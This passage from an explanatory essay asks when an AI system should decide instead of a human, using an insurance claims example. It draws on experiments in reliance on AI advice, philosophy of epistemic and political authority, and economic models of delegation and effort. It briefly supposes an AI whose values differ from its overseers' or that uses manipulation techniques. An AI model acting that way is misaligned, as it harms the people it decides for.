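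The workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% alone to 82.4% with AI. Workers using GPT-4o got 85.1% right, but GPT-4o alone got 88.4%, so by this measure it did best without the person. Workers using Llama got 79.5% right and Llama alone got 78.7%, a difference too small to show which was better.

Kong and colleagues estimate that workers gave the AI's evidence only about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would (β = 0.285, 95% confidence interval 0.246 to 0.322). Someone can discount strong evidence this heavily and still make mostly the same choices as a Bayesian. Suppose the AI is right 99.5% of the time on a question. In the model, a worker with this discount treats it as right about 82% of the time. Workers who said they were very confident were right 79% of the time on their own, so even a very confident worker would follow the AI.

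Some of the apparent distrust may also reflect workers' skill at catching the AI's mistakes. Kong and colleagues measured the AI's evidence on each question by how often the AI got it right in up to 50 attempts. They estimated how strongly the workers' final accuracy depended on that figure. A worker who accepted every right answer and corrected every wrong one would be right on every question, however often the AI failed on it. Her accuracy would not depend on the AI's, so the method would imply that she gave its evidence no weight.

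To see what better-judged reliance could achieve, Kong and colleagues simulated a rule for cases where worker and AI disagreed. It chose the answer more likely to be right, given the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on the question. The rule chose GPT-4o's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points to 87.7%. With Llama, the rule's accuracy was 1.4 points lower than the workers'. Kong and colleagues suggest this is because the workers could read Llama's answers and judge its reasoning, while the rule could not. Encouraging people to follow AI more may therefore help when the system is strong but reduce accuracy when it is weak.

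ChatBench provides much less evidence about double-counting. One method put the overlap at 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, while another put it at 48% and 37%, reversing their order. Estimates of workers' awareness of the overlap were 1 and 0.32, so the data hardly constrain it, although Kong and colleagues reject the possibility that workers ignored the overlap completely. These workers were probably safe from the kind of harm in the first row of the table, because at a weight of 0.285, the formula implies that a weak system harms someone who ignores the overlap only if the overlap exceeds about 86%.

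Both language models date from 2024 and are far weaker than current ones. On exam questions like these, a current model would probably have an even larger lead over the people using it. Users' habits may also have changed, so the quarter weight may not hold today.

The model is also much simpler than the task. It assumes a yes/no decision with both outcomes equally likely, while the workers chose among four options. When one outcome is much more common than the other, as when most claims are valid, the range in which the team does best narrows. The model also assumes that the system conveys all its evidence at the right strength, but a chatbot gives an answer and an argument, often with no usable confidence figure. The formula predicts that GPT-4o alone should be right 84% of the time, but it was right 88.4% of the time. The model is more useful for explaining why a better system can make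 a team worse than for predicting how much worse.

### Combining judgements that stay independent

If an insurer combines the officer's probability and the system's with a fixed formula to avoid human biases, the resulting decisions can be less accurate than either party's alone. Kenny Peng, Nikhil Garg and Jon Kleinberg proved in 2025 that, without further information, this risk applies to every rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into a yes/no decision, unless the rule essentially always defers to the same party.

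Calibration describes each party separately. Suppose the officer gives a claim a 60% chance of being valid and the system gives it 30%. Even if both are calibrated, that doesn't determine what share of the claims with this pair of estimates are valid. If such claims are rare, all of them could be valid, or none. To find out, the insurer needs records of how both performed on the same claims, or a good reason to assume how their errors are related.

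This result is about the worst case, and simple combinations often work well in practice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested one that doesn't require anyone to evaluate advice. A person and an AI system each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. The outcome is always the same as a majority vote among the three, but the second person is needed only when the first two disagree.

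The researchers compared this procedure with ordinary AI advice in ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, detecting faked videos and predicting rearrest. The procedure was more accurate in all ten, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, and by 4.45 points when they pooled the datasets. When the AI also explained its advice, the procedure still did better in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all involving fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time on those reviews, so a human tiebreaker was little better than chance.

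The advantage comes from how the disagreements end. Out of 100 cases, the person and the AI initially disagreed on about 34, and the AI was right in 21 of these. People who received advice switched to the AI's answer only 34% of the time when the AI was right, but kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. They therefore got about 17 or 18 of the 34 right. Tiebreakers chose the correct answer 71% of the time when the AI was right and 47% of the time when it was wrong, so they got about 21 right.

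Always siding with the AI would also have settled 21 of the 34 correctly. On these averages, the procedure recovers most of what people lose by resisting good advice but barely improves on the AI alone, though it did beat the AI on some datasets. The tiebreakers' 47% suggests that independent decisions can still share errors, because a case that misleads the AI is often hard for people too.

Part of the improvement may come from the additional person. The procedure needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases, while the people receiving advice worked alone. A fairer comparison would let them consult a colleague as often. The researchers also simulated the procedure by recombining decisions from earlier experiments, in which nobody had worked this way.

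The procedure also depends on the AI being reasonably accurate. Compared with giving advice, the procedure was about 10 percentage points more accurate when the AI was right and about 12 points less accurate when it was wrong. If those margins stayed the same, the procedure would lose its advantage if the AI were right less than about 53% of the time. The AI was right in 77% of the cases in these datasets.

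An insurer could keep the cost down by using its senior officers only as tiebreakers. In the five datasets where the same people had worked with and without advice, the weakest third gained most from the procedure, 8 points more than from advice, compared with 1.9 points more for the strongest third. The insurer would also collect independent decisions by officers and the system on the same claims. Once it learned which decisions were right, it would have the joint record that, according to Peng and colleagues' theorem, it needs to design a better rule.

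## Does knowing better justify deciding?

If a system judges claims better than the officer does, she has a good reason to believe its outputs. That may not justify letting the system decide, because a refusal also affects a householder, who may care who refused him and why. Philosophers have worked on both questions, and some of the work on belief is now mathematical.

### Replacing one's own reasons or weighing them

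In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski argued that people should let a recognised authority's belief replace their own reasons, a view called *preemption*. They still have those reasons but don't weigh them. In Zagzebski's example, a driver who stops at a red light because the law requires it sets aside her hurry and her fear of a fine. In a review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, Baril notes that Zagzebski counts even thermometers and GPS systems as authorities, so a claims system could presumably be one too.

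The main argument for preemption comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose the system is right on 90 claims in 100 and the officer on 70. She decides each claim first, then gives the system's answer some extra weight if it differs from hers. She makes mistakes at the system's rate where she follows it and at her own higher rate where she overrules it, so she has to follow it every time to reach 90.

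Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, argues that an expert's judgement is evidence to weigh along with everything else one knows, as jurors weigh an expert witness. She points out that someone who gives the expert's judgement enough weight to always prevail will have the same track record as someone who preempts, or lets that judgement replace her own reasons. A person can do even better by following the expert except when she knows the expert is wrong, but this requires using her own evidence.

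Absurd advice is a harder case for preemption. Zagzebski imagines a physician who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour for life, and argues that such advice can destroy the patient's belief that the physician is an authority. Lackey objects that the patient can see the advice is absurd only by weighing it against what she already knows. She also asks what a person should do when two authorities disagree. Someone who preempts for years will have ignored a lot of evidence, which leaves her badly placed if she later rejects the authority.

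Much of the dispute depends on a condition in Raz's argument, that "there is no other relevant information available". If the officer knows only the two track records, she should always follow the system. If she has a plumber's note that the system hasn't seen, or if the system marks its doubtful cases, she will do better by weighing the evidence well. Lackey is therefore right about an ideal reasoner. But an officer who overrules the system because she feels certain gains only if she is right more than half the time she does so, and the experiments on AI advice suggest that many people would not be. For them, preemption may be the better working rule even though its philosophical defence is weak.

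### When the authority is an AI system

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) applies both views to AI and argues that the usual objections to preemption become stronger. Users may assume that an accurate system has already considered whatever they know, and the system may show no hesitation to warn them of an error. A doctor who replaces her own reasons with an unexplained diagnosis is left with no medical reasons.

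Lange proposes that people defer to a system with a proven advantage by default, but withhold or reconsider their deference in four situations:

- The question is outside the area in which someone has validated the system, such as a theft claim sent to a system tested on water damage.
- There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent evidence that the system plausibly did not consider.

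Lange calls this a total-evidence view, meaning that the output adds to the user's own reasons. In practice, it looks more like preemption with exceptions, because a user who notices none of the four situations defers. The view also depends on people noticing these situations, and most participants in the heart-sound experiment did not notice that their system had stopped working.

Lange acknowledges that few current systems qualify for this kind of deference. Narrow medical-imaging tools come close if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) goes further, arguing that AI systems cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate their predictions are. A lack of expertise may not matter much for belief, since people can sensibly believe a thermometer, but it matters more when somebody has to answer questions about a decision.

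### Total trust

On the simplest account of deference, a person who learns an expert's probability adopts it as her own. This account fails for *modest* experts, who are not certain that their own opinions are the ones to defer to. In *Deference Done Better*, Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) instead say that a person defers to an expert if she would rather have any decision made with the expert's probabilities than with her own. They compare this to giving the expert power of attorney.

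They prove that this preference is equivalent to a condition on beliefs called *total trust*. A person totally trusts an expert if, for every quantity X and every number t,

E(X | the expert expects X to be at least t) ≥ t

where E is her own expectation. In other words, once she learns that the expert's estimate of X is t or higher, her own estimate must be t or higher too. Suppose the insurer could sue a careless plumber. If the officer learns that the system expects to recover at least £3,000, she must expect at least £3,000 too, though she may expect more.

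The theorem states that a person is willing to delegate every decision exactly when she totally trusts the expert. To see why total trust is necessary, suppose the officer would expect only £2,800 on learning that the system expects £3,000 or more, and the plumber offers to settle for £2,999. The system will sue whenever it expects at least £3,000, but in those cases she would rather take the settlement, so she would not delegate this decision.

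Total trust is sufficient when there are two options, such as suing and settling. Let X be the payoff from suing minus the payoff from settling. If the system expects X to be at least zero, an officer who totally trusts it will agree once she learns this. So she never expects its choice to be the worse one. The full proof covers any number of options.

Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, give an example with two possible states of the world, which here can be a burst pipe and a slow leak. The officer thinks they are equally likely. Paying earns 1 if the pipe burst and loses 1 if it leaked slowly, and refusing does the reverse. The system's probabilities depend on which state is the true one:

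| True cause | System's probability of a burst pipe | System's probability of a slow leak | System's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burst pipe | 80% | 20% | Pay | +1 |
| Slow leak | 10% | 90% | Refuse | +1 |

If the pipe burst, the system's probabilities give an expected payoff of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 for paying and −0.6 for refusing, so it pays. If it was a slow leak, they give 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for refusing, so it refuses. The officer expects 0 from either choice if she decides herself and 1 if she delegates, so she should delegate. She totally trusts the system but would not adopt its probabilities. If she learned that it assigned 80% to a burst pipe, she would be certain that the pipe had burst, because it assigns 80% only when that is the cause.

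Dorst and colleagues also describe an *anti-expert*, which gives 80% to the wrong cause in each state. Delegating to it would lose 1 every time, but an officer who knew this and could see its output could be right every time by doing the opposite. Both systems are perfectly informative in Blackwell's sense, yet only one is fit to decide. So high knowledge quality, measured by what a well-informed user could learn from the output, doesn't even show that delegating would be good for that user.

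The theorem compares delegating with deciding without the expert's opinion. If a Bayesian officer could see the system's choice first, without spending time, effort or money, she would never do worse by keeping the decision, since she could copy that choice. Delegation would then need another justification, such as a lack of time or the mistakes real people make when they use advice.

### Different values and more options

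So far, the system has had the same goals as the officer. Herrmann and colleagues drop this assumption and prove that delegating *every* decision then requires near-perfect alignment. For the officer to be willing to delegate everything, the system must prefer one action to another whenever she would do so after learning exactly what the system believes and values.

The proof assumes that the system is certain of its own beliefs and values, and that the possible decisions are varied enough to isolate any disagreement. Suppose the system agrees with the officer about everything except doubtful claims from people in financial hardship, which it would refuse and she would pay. Some possible decision then has two options that differ only in how they treat those claims. She would do worse by delegating that decision, and a promise to delegate everything would include it. One small disagreement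 is therefore enough to rule out delegating everything, even if the system knows far more than she does.

Delegating one kind of decision is much easier to justify, because the insurer can leave out the decisions where the disagreement matters. It can also accept some disagreement if the system's other advantages outweigh it. Herrmann and colleagues compare the expected harm from each party's errors over the decisions likely to arise, judged by the delegating party's values. Suppose that, on 100 burst-pipe claims of equal value, the officer would make 20 errors. The system would make 11, 6 because it gets the facts wrong and 5 because it gives too much weight to saving money. She should delegate these claims, but she might still keep the hardship cases, where giving too much weight to saving money would do more harm.

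A person can even delegate to a forecaster whose probabilities she thinks are badly wrong. In another example from Herrmann and colleagues, someone who thinks rain is 50% likely will be offered a bet that pays $1 if it rains, at a price she doesn't yet know. A forecaster will announce a 60% or 40% chance of rain. She believes the forecaster is so underconfident that it will certainly rain if he announces 60% and certainly stay dry if he announces 40%.

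If a bet on rain costs between 40 and 60 cents, the forecaster buys it only when it will rain, so the person delegating does better than she would alone. At any other price, the forecaster makes the same choice she would have made alone, so she loses nothing. She should therefore delegate whatever the price, even though she would disagree with some of the forecaster's choices. For example, if the price is 90 cents and the forecaster announces a 60% chance of rain, the forecaster will decline the bet, but she would want to take it after hearing the forecast.

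The system may also have options that the officer lacks, which Herrmann and colleagues call greater *reach*. In their example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and values, and each opens a box only if its average payoff is at least zero. Alice has access to three boxes, and her decisions on them earn an average of 2, 0 and 0, or about 0.67 per box. Bob has access to those three and two more, worth 2.5 and 5, so he averages 1.9 per box. Alice should let Bob act for her, and would gain even if he kept a fee of 1 per box.

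Greater reach can also make delegation worse. An AI system might have access to sophisticated manipulation techniques, or might enter high-stakes automated negotiations that no person would have started. The insurer would then have to judge both the situations the system gets into and how well it handles them.

### What expected utility leaves out

These results assume that both parties maximise expected utility, meaning that each picks the option with the highest value averaged over its possible outcomes. Herrmann and colleagues accept that this rarely holds in practice. AI systems built on neural networks may have preferences that are circular or change with context. The researchers argue that if universal delegation already requires near-perfect alignment between two rational parties who understand each other, it can only be harder with such systems.

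This is plausible, though the theorem doesn't cover inconsistent systems. The case for limited delegation depends less on the assumption, since the insurer can count a system's errors on a sample of claims without knowing whether the system maximises anything. But the insurer also has to predict how the system will handle new claims. If the system's answer changes when a householder words the same claim differently, last year's record is weaker evidence of how it will perform next year.

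The model assumes that an option has the same payoff whoever chooses it, which may not hold for people either. Some people want to keep a say in the decision, as Dietvorst's participants seemed to when they could adjust an algorithm's forecasts, and the model gives this no value. It also leaves out how delegation changes people's effort, a question organisational economists study.

More importantly, the model leaves out the householder. It assumes a person already has the right to decide and tests whether she would gain by handing the decision over. If she would, she has a reason to delegate, but that doesn't show that the people affected have to accept the result.

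### What makes you boss?

In *Artificial Intelligence, Government Decisions and Legitimate Authority*, Cyr (2019) distinguishes a *theoretical authority*, which gives people reasons to believe something, from a *practical authority*, which gives them reasons to act. The best-known argument for moving from theoretical to practical authority is Raz's *normal justification thesis*. It holds that a party normally has authority over a person if she would better comply with the reasons that already apply to her by treating its directives as binding than by trying to follow those reasons herself.

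If the officer's job is to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones, and she would do this better by obeying the system, the thesis seems to give the system authority over her. That authority would vary from person to person. The system might have authority over a trainee on theft claims but not over a colleague who judges those claims better than it does.

Raz limits the thesis to matters where getting the answer right is more important than deciding for oneself. Even if an adviser could choose a person's spouse more wisely than she could, the adviser would not gain the right to choose. Raz's account also requires that people can know the authority is legitimate, meaning that they can form reliable beliefs about its legitimacy. Placani criticizes the account on the basis of this condition in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. Many AI systems would have difficulty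 meeting the condition, because people often can't tell how good a system is.

The thesis also fits the officer better than the householder. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, describes his subject as the justification of subjecting one's will to another's. An officer ordered to follow the system does that, but the householder isn't obeying anyone when the insurer refuses to pay him. He is subject to the insurer's power. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) treats legitimacy as a relation between the people who wield power through automated systems and the people subject to it. Showing that the officer would do her job better by obeying the system does not address that relation.

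Political authority raises a similar difficulty. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture the conditions for legitimate democratic authority. A citizen who understands taxation better than parliament still has to pay the tax parliament sets, and a foreign economist with a better tax code has no right to impose it.

David Estlund gave the objection its best-known form in his 2008 book *Democratic Authority*. He accepts that political questions can have better and worse answers and that some people know more about them than others, but he denies that knowing more is enough to entitle someone to rule. He replies that the expert may be correct, but "what makes you boss?" Estlund argues that a justification of political power has to be acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the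 experts are or suspect them of hidden biases. Knowledge still matters in his account, since he defends democracy partly because he thinks it tends to make good decisions.

John Danaher extended this argument to AI in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). If better knowledge gave a right to rule, an accurate enough algorithm would have that right too. Danaher thinks algocracy, or rule by algorithm, threatens the legitimacy of public decisions because people may no longer be able to take part in them or understand them. He doubts that either resisting such systems or finding ways to live with them, such as human review, will work without people giving up other things they value.

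These arguments are strongest against governments, because people can't easily opt out of a tax office or a court. The householder signed a contract that lets the insurer assess his claim. If he asks why the system may decide it, the insurer can answer that the contract gives the company the right to decide, and that the company has delegated that right to the system within a stated scope. The system's accuracy is a reason for delegating the right. That answer is weaker if he had no realistic choice of insurer, or if the contract never mentioned automated decisions.

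### Reasons and someone to answer for them

Suppose the system correctly refuses a claim but nobody can tell the householder why. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that even a correct decision looks arbitrary when the people affected can't get a justification they understand. It says they also need an identifiable author and a meaningful chance of reconsideration, without which algorithmic governance becomes "governance by no one".

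An insurer could respond by proving afterwards that the refusal was right. According to *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), this would show that the decision was substantively justified, but not that the procedure was legitimate or that the right party made the decision. *Automatic Authorities* (2024) argues that who decides matters because people can't govern themselves collectively if those who exercise power over them have no authority to do so.

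Because the most powerful AI systems are so inscrutable, *Lecture I* (2024) doubts that they can satisfy even a publicity requirement, roughly the demand that people can know how and why others exercise power over them. Human officials can't fully explain their own thinking either, but their institutions can still publish rules, keep records and hold hearings. An insurer could do much of this with an opaque system, but it couldn't honestly give a reason for a refusal if nobody knew the reason.

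Lackey gives an example of a correct answer that falls short even though it comes from a competent human. Matilda, an oncologist, tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She knows this only because a reliable colleague told her just before the appointment, without giving her the test results or reasons. Lackey thinks Matilda knows the diagnosis but isn't in a position to assert it as an expert, because she couldn't answer the patient's questions. An officer who passes on a refusal that she can't explain is in much the same position, so her signature alone would not give the householder someone who can answer for the decision.

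### Acting on what one knows

A different objection is that the output may not give the officer enough to act on. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley proposed in *Knowledge and Action* (2008) that a person should treat something as a reason for acting only if she knows it. Many philosophers hold that nobody can know from the odds alone that a lottery ticket will lose, however long the odds are. If so, a 90% confidence figure may not let the officer know that *this* leak was slow. She would know at most that a slow leak is 90% likely.

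Hawthorne and Stanley allow people to act on known probabilities, so their rule would let her use the figure, but not close the file as if the slow leak were an established fact. She could honestly tell the householder that claims like his are usually invalid, but not that his pipe leaked slowly, because the figure is about other people's floors.

Some philosophers, including Stanley, think knowledge itself becomes harder to have as the stakes rise. Others keep the standard for knowledge fixed and say action sometimes requires more than knowledge. Jessica Brown's example is a surgeon who knows which kidney to remove but should still check the patient's records before operating.

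Expected utility can explain much of this without any special rule about knowledge. In the earlier example, 10% of recommendations were wrong and a check corrected 80% of those. At these rates, a check that costs £50 is worthwhile only if a mistake costs more than £625, so the officer should skip the check when a mistake would cost £400 and run it when a mistake would cost £40,000. The system is equally reliable in both cases, but higher stakes justify finding out more before acting.

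Stakes can therefore limit a system's authority even when its accuracy doesn't change. But higher stakes don't automatically favour a human decision. If the officer can't improve on the system's judgement, having her check it will add cost and perhaps errors.

### The cost of withholding authority

Keeping a better system from deciding also harms people. Lange warns that irrational scepticism can lead people to reject better judgements in favour of less reliable human reasoning. Suppose doctors who receive a system's advice detect 90 of every 100 cancers, and the system alone would detect 94 with no more false alarms. A rule that doctors must always have the final say would leave four more people undiagnosed. Those four could also ask for a justification, and being told that a human made the decision might not satisfy them.

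Estlund's objection doesn't remove this drawback. He shows that accuracy alone doesn't confer authority, but accuracy can still give whoever holds the authority a strong reason to delegate it. In medicine, a doctor could ask the patient which she prefers, and her consent would give the permission that accuracy can't. Applicants for public benefits usually have no such choice, so the case for giving them explanations and appeals is stronger. Some laws already give people such rights.

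An institution may be able to combine a more accurate system with an answerable official by letting the system decide first and giving people a reason, a named official and an appeal. Suppose the insurer's system refuses 100 claims, 10 of them wrongly, and 20 householders appeal, including 8 of those 10. If the officer reverses 6 of the 8 wrong refusals and 3 of the 12 correct ones, mistakes fall from 10 to 7. If she instead reverses 7 of the 12 correct refusals, mistakes rise to 11, and the insurer has to decide whether giving people a hearing is worth one more mistake.

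## Who should decide when good advice makes people work less?

People have less reason to study a file if they expect someone to overrule them. An insurer that gives its claims system more authority may therefore get less effort from its claims officer. Better advice from the system can also reduce her effort, even if she keeps the final say. Economists first modelled this problem for managers and their staff, and later extended the models to people and AI.

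### Authority follows information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a manager and a subordinate officer who have to choose one project from several. For example, the projects might be different ways of repairing a householder's floor, where the manager wants a cheap repair that lasts and the officer wants one with less paperwork. At first neither knows which project is which, and some are so bad that choosing blindly would be worse than doing nothing. Each can investigate, and an investigation reveals either everything or nothing.

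The manager has formal authority. If his investigation succeeds, he picks his favourite plan, whatever the officer proposes. If only hers succeeds, he approves her proposal, because her favourite is still worth something to the company and he knows of no better plan. Aghion and Tirole call this rubber-stamping, and it gives the officer real authority. If his investigations succeed 30% of the time and hers 80%, he decides 30% of the claims and she decides 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%. On the other 14%, neither of them knows enough to act.

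An AI system gains real authority in the same way when the officer signs its proposals without looking into the claims herself.

The officer's work benefits her only when the manager has learned nothing, so she works less when he investigates more, and he can gain by knowing less. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that encourage subordinates in this way, including a boss with too many people to supervise, urgent deadlines and a boss's reputation for staying out of minor matters. Delegating formal authority encourages the officer further because the manager can no longer overrule her, but the company then has to accept her favourite plan whenever she finds it.

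Who holds authority also affects what a subordinate shares. In the model, she gains from helping her boss become better informed only if she likes his favourite plan well enough. An officer might similarly avoid writing the detailed notes that would help train a system to overrule her, although the model covers only people.

### When to delegate to someone with different aims

Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, considers an agent who already knows more than her boss. The boss can delegate the decision to her, or ask for her advice and decide himself. When their aims differ, she has a reason to shade her advice and he has a reason to discount it, so some of her information is lost. Dessein shows that the boss should delegate as long as the conflict between their aims is not too large relative to his uncertainty.

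To illustrate the comparison, suppose a repair could cost anything from £0 to £10,000, with every amount equally likely. The officer knows the cost but wants to pay £1,000 more than the company would. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the actual payment and the payment it wants.

If she decides, the company overpays by £1,000 every time. If the manager asks her for the figure, she will exaggerate, and he will expect her to. She can credibly tell him only whether the cost is above or below £3,000, and he will then pay £6,500 if it is above or £1,500 if it is below. His typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is about £1,760, which is more than £1,000, so he should delegate. On these assumptions, he should do so until her bias reaches about £2,900, the standard deviation of the cost before anyone investigates.

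Dessein also finds that keeping a veto usually makes the boss worse off unless the conflict is extreme. This is a problem for companies that treat a human veto as a safeguard with no downside, though the result concerns an adviser who deliberately shapes her proposals to suit herself. Who holds formal authority may also make little difference. Deimen and Szalay describe a model in which the informed party gets its way in either case.

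### What happens to effort as the AI improves

Dessein's agent already has her information. In *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) return to an agent who has to work for it, and replace the manager's investigation with an AI system. The system's capability, E, is the probability that it identifies the value of every plan. If it does, it picks the plan the insurer likes best. The officer's effort, e, is the probability that she learns these values, and more effort is more burdensome to her. The insurer first decides whether she or the system has the final say. She knows E and chooses her effort accordingly.

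The company gets B from its own favourite plan and αB from the officer's favourite, where α is at most 1 and measures how well her aims match the company's. Likewise, the officer gets b from her own favourite and βb from the company's. Both get zero if nothing is done.

If the AI has authority, the company's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB

The first term covers claims where the system finds the answer. The second covers claims where only the officer does, so the company accepts her favourite. If the officer has authority, the payoff is

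eαB + (1 − e)EB

She now uses her own favourite whenever she finds it, and takes the system's suggestion only when she has found nothing.

How hard she works depends on what she gains from a little more effort. When the AI has authority, her effort matters only on the share 1 − E of claims where the system has found nothing. Success there gets her b instead of zero, so her gain per unit of effort is (1 − E)b. When she has authority, success gets her b on every claim, but if she fails she still receives βb whenever the system succeeds, so her gain is (1 − βE)b. Both gains shrink as E rises, so a better system makes her work less whoever has authority. Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it.

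In the paper's quadratic case, effort costs her e²/2. If b and B are both 1, she chooses e = 1 − E under AI authority and e = 1 − βE under her own. The company's payoff under AI authority becomes

E + α(1 − E)²

The table uses α = 0.9. The last two columns also need a value for β, here 0.5.

| System's capability (E) | Her effort if the AI decides | Company's payoff | Her effort if she decides | Company's payoff |
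|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 1.00 | 0.900 | 1.00 | 0.900 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.725 | 0.75 | 0.800 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.836 | 0.60 | 0.860 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.909 | 0.55 | 0.900 |

Giving decision authority to a system that succeeds on half of the claims reduces the payoff from 0.9 to 0.725. If the officer had kept working as hard, the payoff would have risen to 0.95, so her reduced effort accounts for the whole loss. With authority, the system raises the payoff only if E, the share of claims on which it succeeds, exceeds 2 − 1/α, or about 0.89.

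A weak system does less damage if the officer decides, but the payoff then rises above 0.9 only when E is above 0.9. At that point the AI should have authority instead, because AI authority gives a higher payoff than hers once E passes 0.875. In this example, the insurer should therefore use no AI until it can get a very good system, and then let that system decide.

Authority motivates the officer only because she dislikes the system's choices. If β were 0.9, she would be nearly as happy with the company's favourite as with her own. At E = 0.5, the company would then get 0.720 if she decided, slightly less than under AI authority. The working paper gives a shortcut condition that would favour AI authority in every quadratic case with α above E. However, the condition seems to invert the ratio of the two efforts, and the payoffs in the table contradict it.

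### Replacement, augmentation, unreliable and antagonistic AI

Weak AI looks bad in the table partly because the officer always finds the answer when she works alone. Suppose instead that the choice of plan matters half as much to her (b = 0.5). Without AI, she then finds the answer half the time and the payoff is 0.45. A system with E = 0.5 raises the payoff to about 0.61 if the system decides and to 0.65 if she decides.

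Athey and colleagues classify AI systems by who should have authority and whether the company would want a better system:

- **Replacement AI** has authority and is good enough that the company gains from improving it until it needs no human help.
- **Augmentation AI** advises a person who keeps authority. Improvements still benefit the company because they reduce her effort only slightly, as with the less motivated officer.
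- **Unreliable AI** has authority, but the company deliberately makes it less capable than it could be, so that people keep working.
- **Antagonistic AI** advises a person who keeps authority, and it makes suggestions she particularly dislikes, so that she works harder to avoid them.

Deliberate unreliability makes most sense if effort collapses rather than declining gradually. Suppose the officer either investigates fully, which lowers her payoff by 0.3, or doesn't investigate at all, and b is again 1. Under AI authority, she investigates as long as 1 − E is at least 0.3. A system with E = 0.7 gives the company 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97. One with E = 0.9 gives it only 0.9, because she no longer investigates.

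A company that owned the better system could get 0.97 by withholding its answers on a random two ninths of the claims, as long as the officer couldn't tell in advance which ones. With the quadratic cost, however, effort falls gradually, and the company should use either the most capable system available or none, never a deliberately mediocre one.

The less motivated officer can illustrate antagonistic AI. If the insurer changes the system's suggestions so that they are worth 10% less to the company and nothing to her, she goes back to working as hard as she would without AI, and the payoff rises from 0.65 to 0.675.

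An antagonistic system may also be fairer than the person using it. Miller (2020), in an article for Stanford's business school, recounts Athey's example of hiring managers who prefer people like themselves. An unbiased system might provoke them into reading every application to argue for their favourites. The company could stop the bias by letting the system overrule them, but the managers would then have less reason to read the applications.

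### What the model assumes about the system and the officer

In the basic model, the system either finds the best plan or reports nothing, so it never gives a wrong answer. Real language models, however, often answer questions they should decline. In another version of the model, the system can suggest worse plans, but the officer knows how often this happens.

In the model, the officer also knows E exactly. If she instead believes that E is 0.9 when it has fallen to 0.5, she puts in an effort of only 0.1 under AI authority, and the payoff is 0.545 instead of the 0.725 the company would get if she knew the truth. Most physicians in the heart-sound experiment failed to notice such a decline. The opposite mistake helps the company. If the officer thinks that E is 0.5 when it is 0.9, the payoff rises from 0.909 to 0.945.

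The model also leaves out the cost of improving the AI and the officer's salary. At E = 0.9, AI authority yields 0.909 with her and 0.9 without her, so almost any salary would make it more profitable to dismiss her. But the model also omits the value of the time she saves. If she spends that time on other claims, the system is worth more than the table shows.

This analysis assumes that only the worker's effort changes. The company can't pay her for catching mistakes, she doesn't mind if the system overrules her in public, and she never loses skill through lack of practice. Changing any of these assumptions could change who should decide.

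### Recruiters with better and worse AI

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested whether better AI makes people less careful. 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 résumés for a software-engineering job and chose candidates to interview, whom they had to judge only on mathematical ability. The résumés came from an international survey of adult skills that included mathematics scores, so Dell'Acqua could check the recruiters' choices. Each recruiter was randomly assigned a perfect AI system, a good one, a worse one or none, and knew which.

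Recruiters using the worse system were more accurate than those using the better one. They also spent longer on the résumés and were less likely to accept recommendations automatically. Experienced recruiters accounted for these results. They improved on the worse system's advice, but their independence made them less accurate when the system was perfect.

The differences in recruiters' accuracy were small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculates from the paper's results that recruiters were right 72.3% of the time without AI, 75.4% with the worse system and 74.4% with the better one. On its own, the worse system was right about 75% of the time and the better one about 85%. Compared with giving recruiters the better system, a company that cared only about accuracy would gain about ten percentage points by letting that system decide, and only one point by giving recruiters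 the worse system.

Collins also points out that the descriptions of the two systems differed in more than the accuracy figure. Recruiters read that the better system performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the worse one performed "well" and made "some". Either the wording or the number could have changed their behaviour. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would appear in a repeat of the experiment, but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for the prediction that better AI reduces effort than for buying worse AI.

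Dell'Acqua's own model also limits how much harm reduced effort can do. A recruiter can either check a case, which takes effort but guarantees the right decision, or follow the machine with no effort. She checks only when the machine's chance of being wrong exceeds the effort of checking, measured as a fraction of what a right decision is worth to her. A more precise machine leads her to check fewer cases, so mistakes can increase. But if the effort of checking equals 5% of the value of a right decision, her overall error rate can't exceed 5%. The real recruiters made far more mistakes than that even without AI, so extra effort probably couldn't have corrected most of them.

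### Umpires under review

In professional tennis, letting a machine overrule umpires seems to have made them more careful. From 2006, top tournaments let players challenge an umpire's line call, and Hawk-Eye, a camera system that tracks the ball, settled the challenge. In *AI Oversight and Human Mistakes* (2024), David Almog and colleagues compared umpires' calls before and after the change, using Hawk-Eye's record of where the ball landed.

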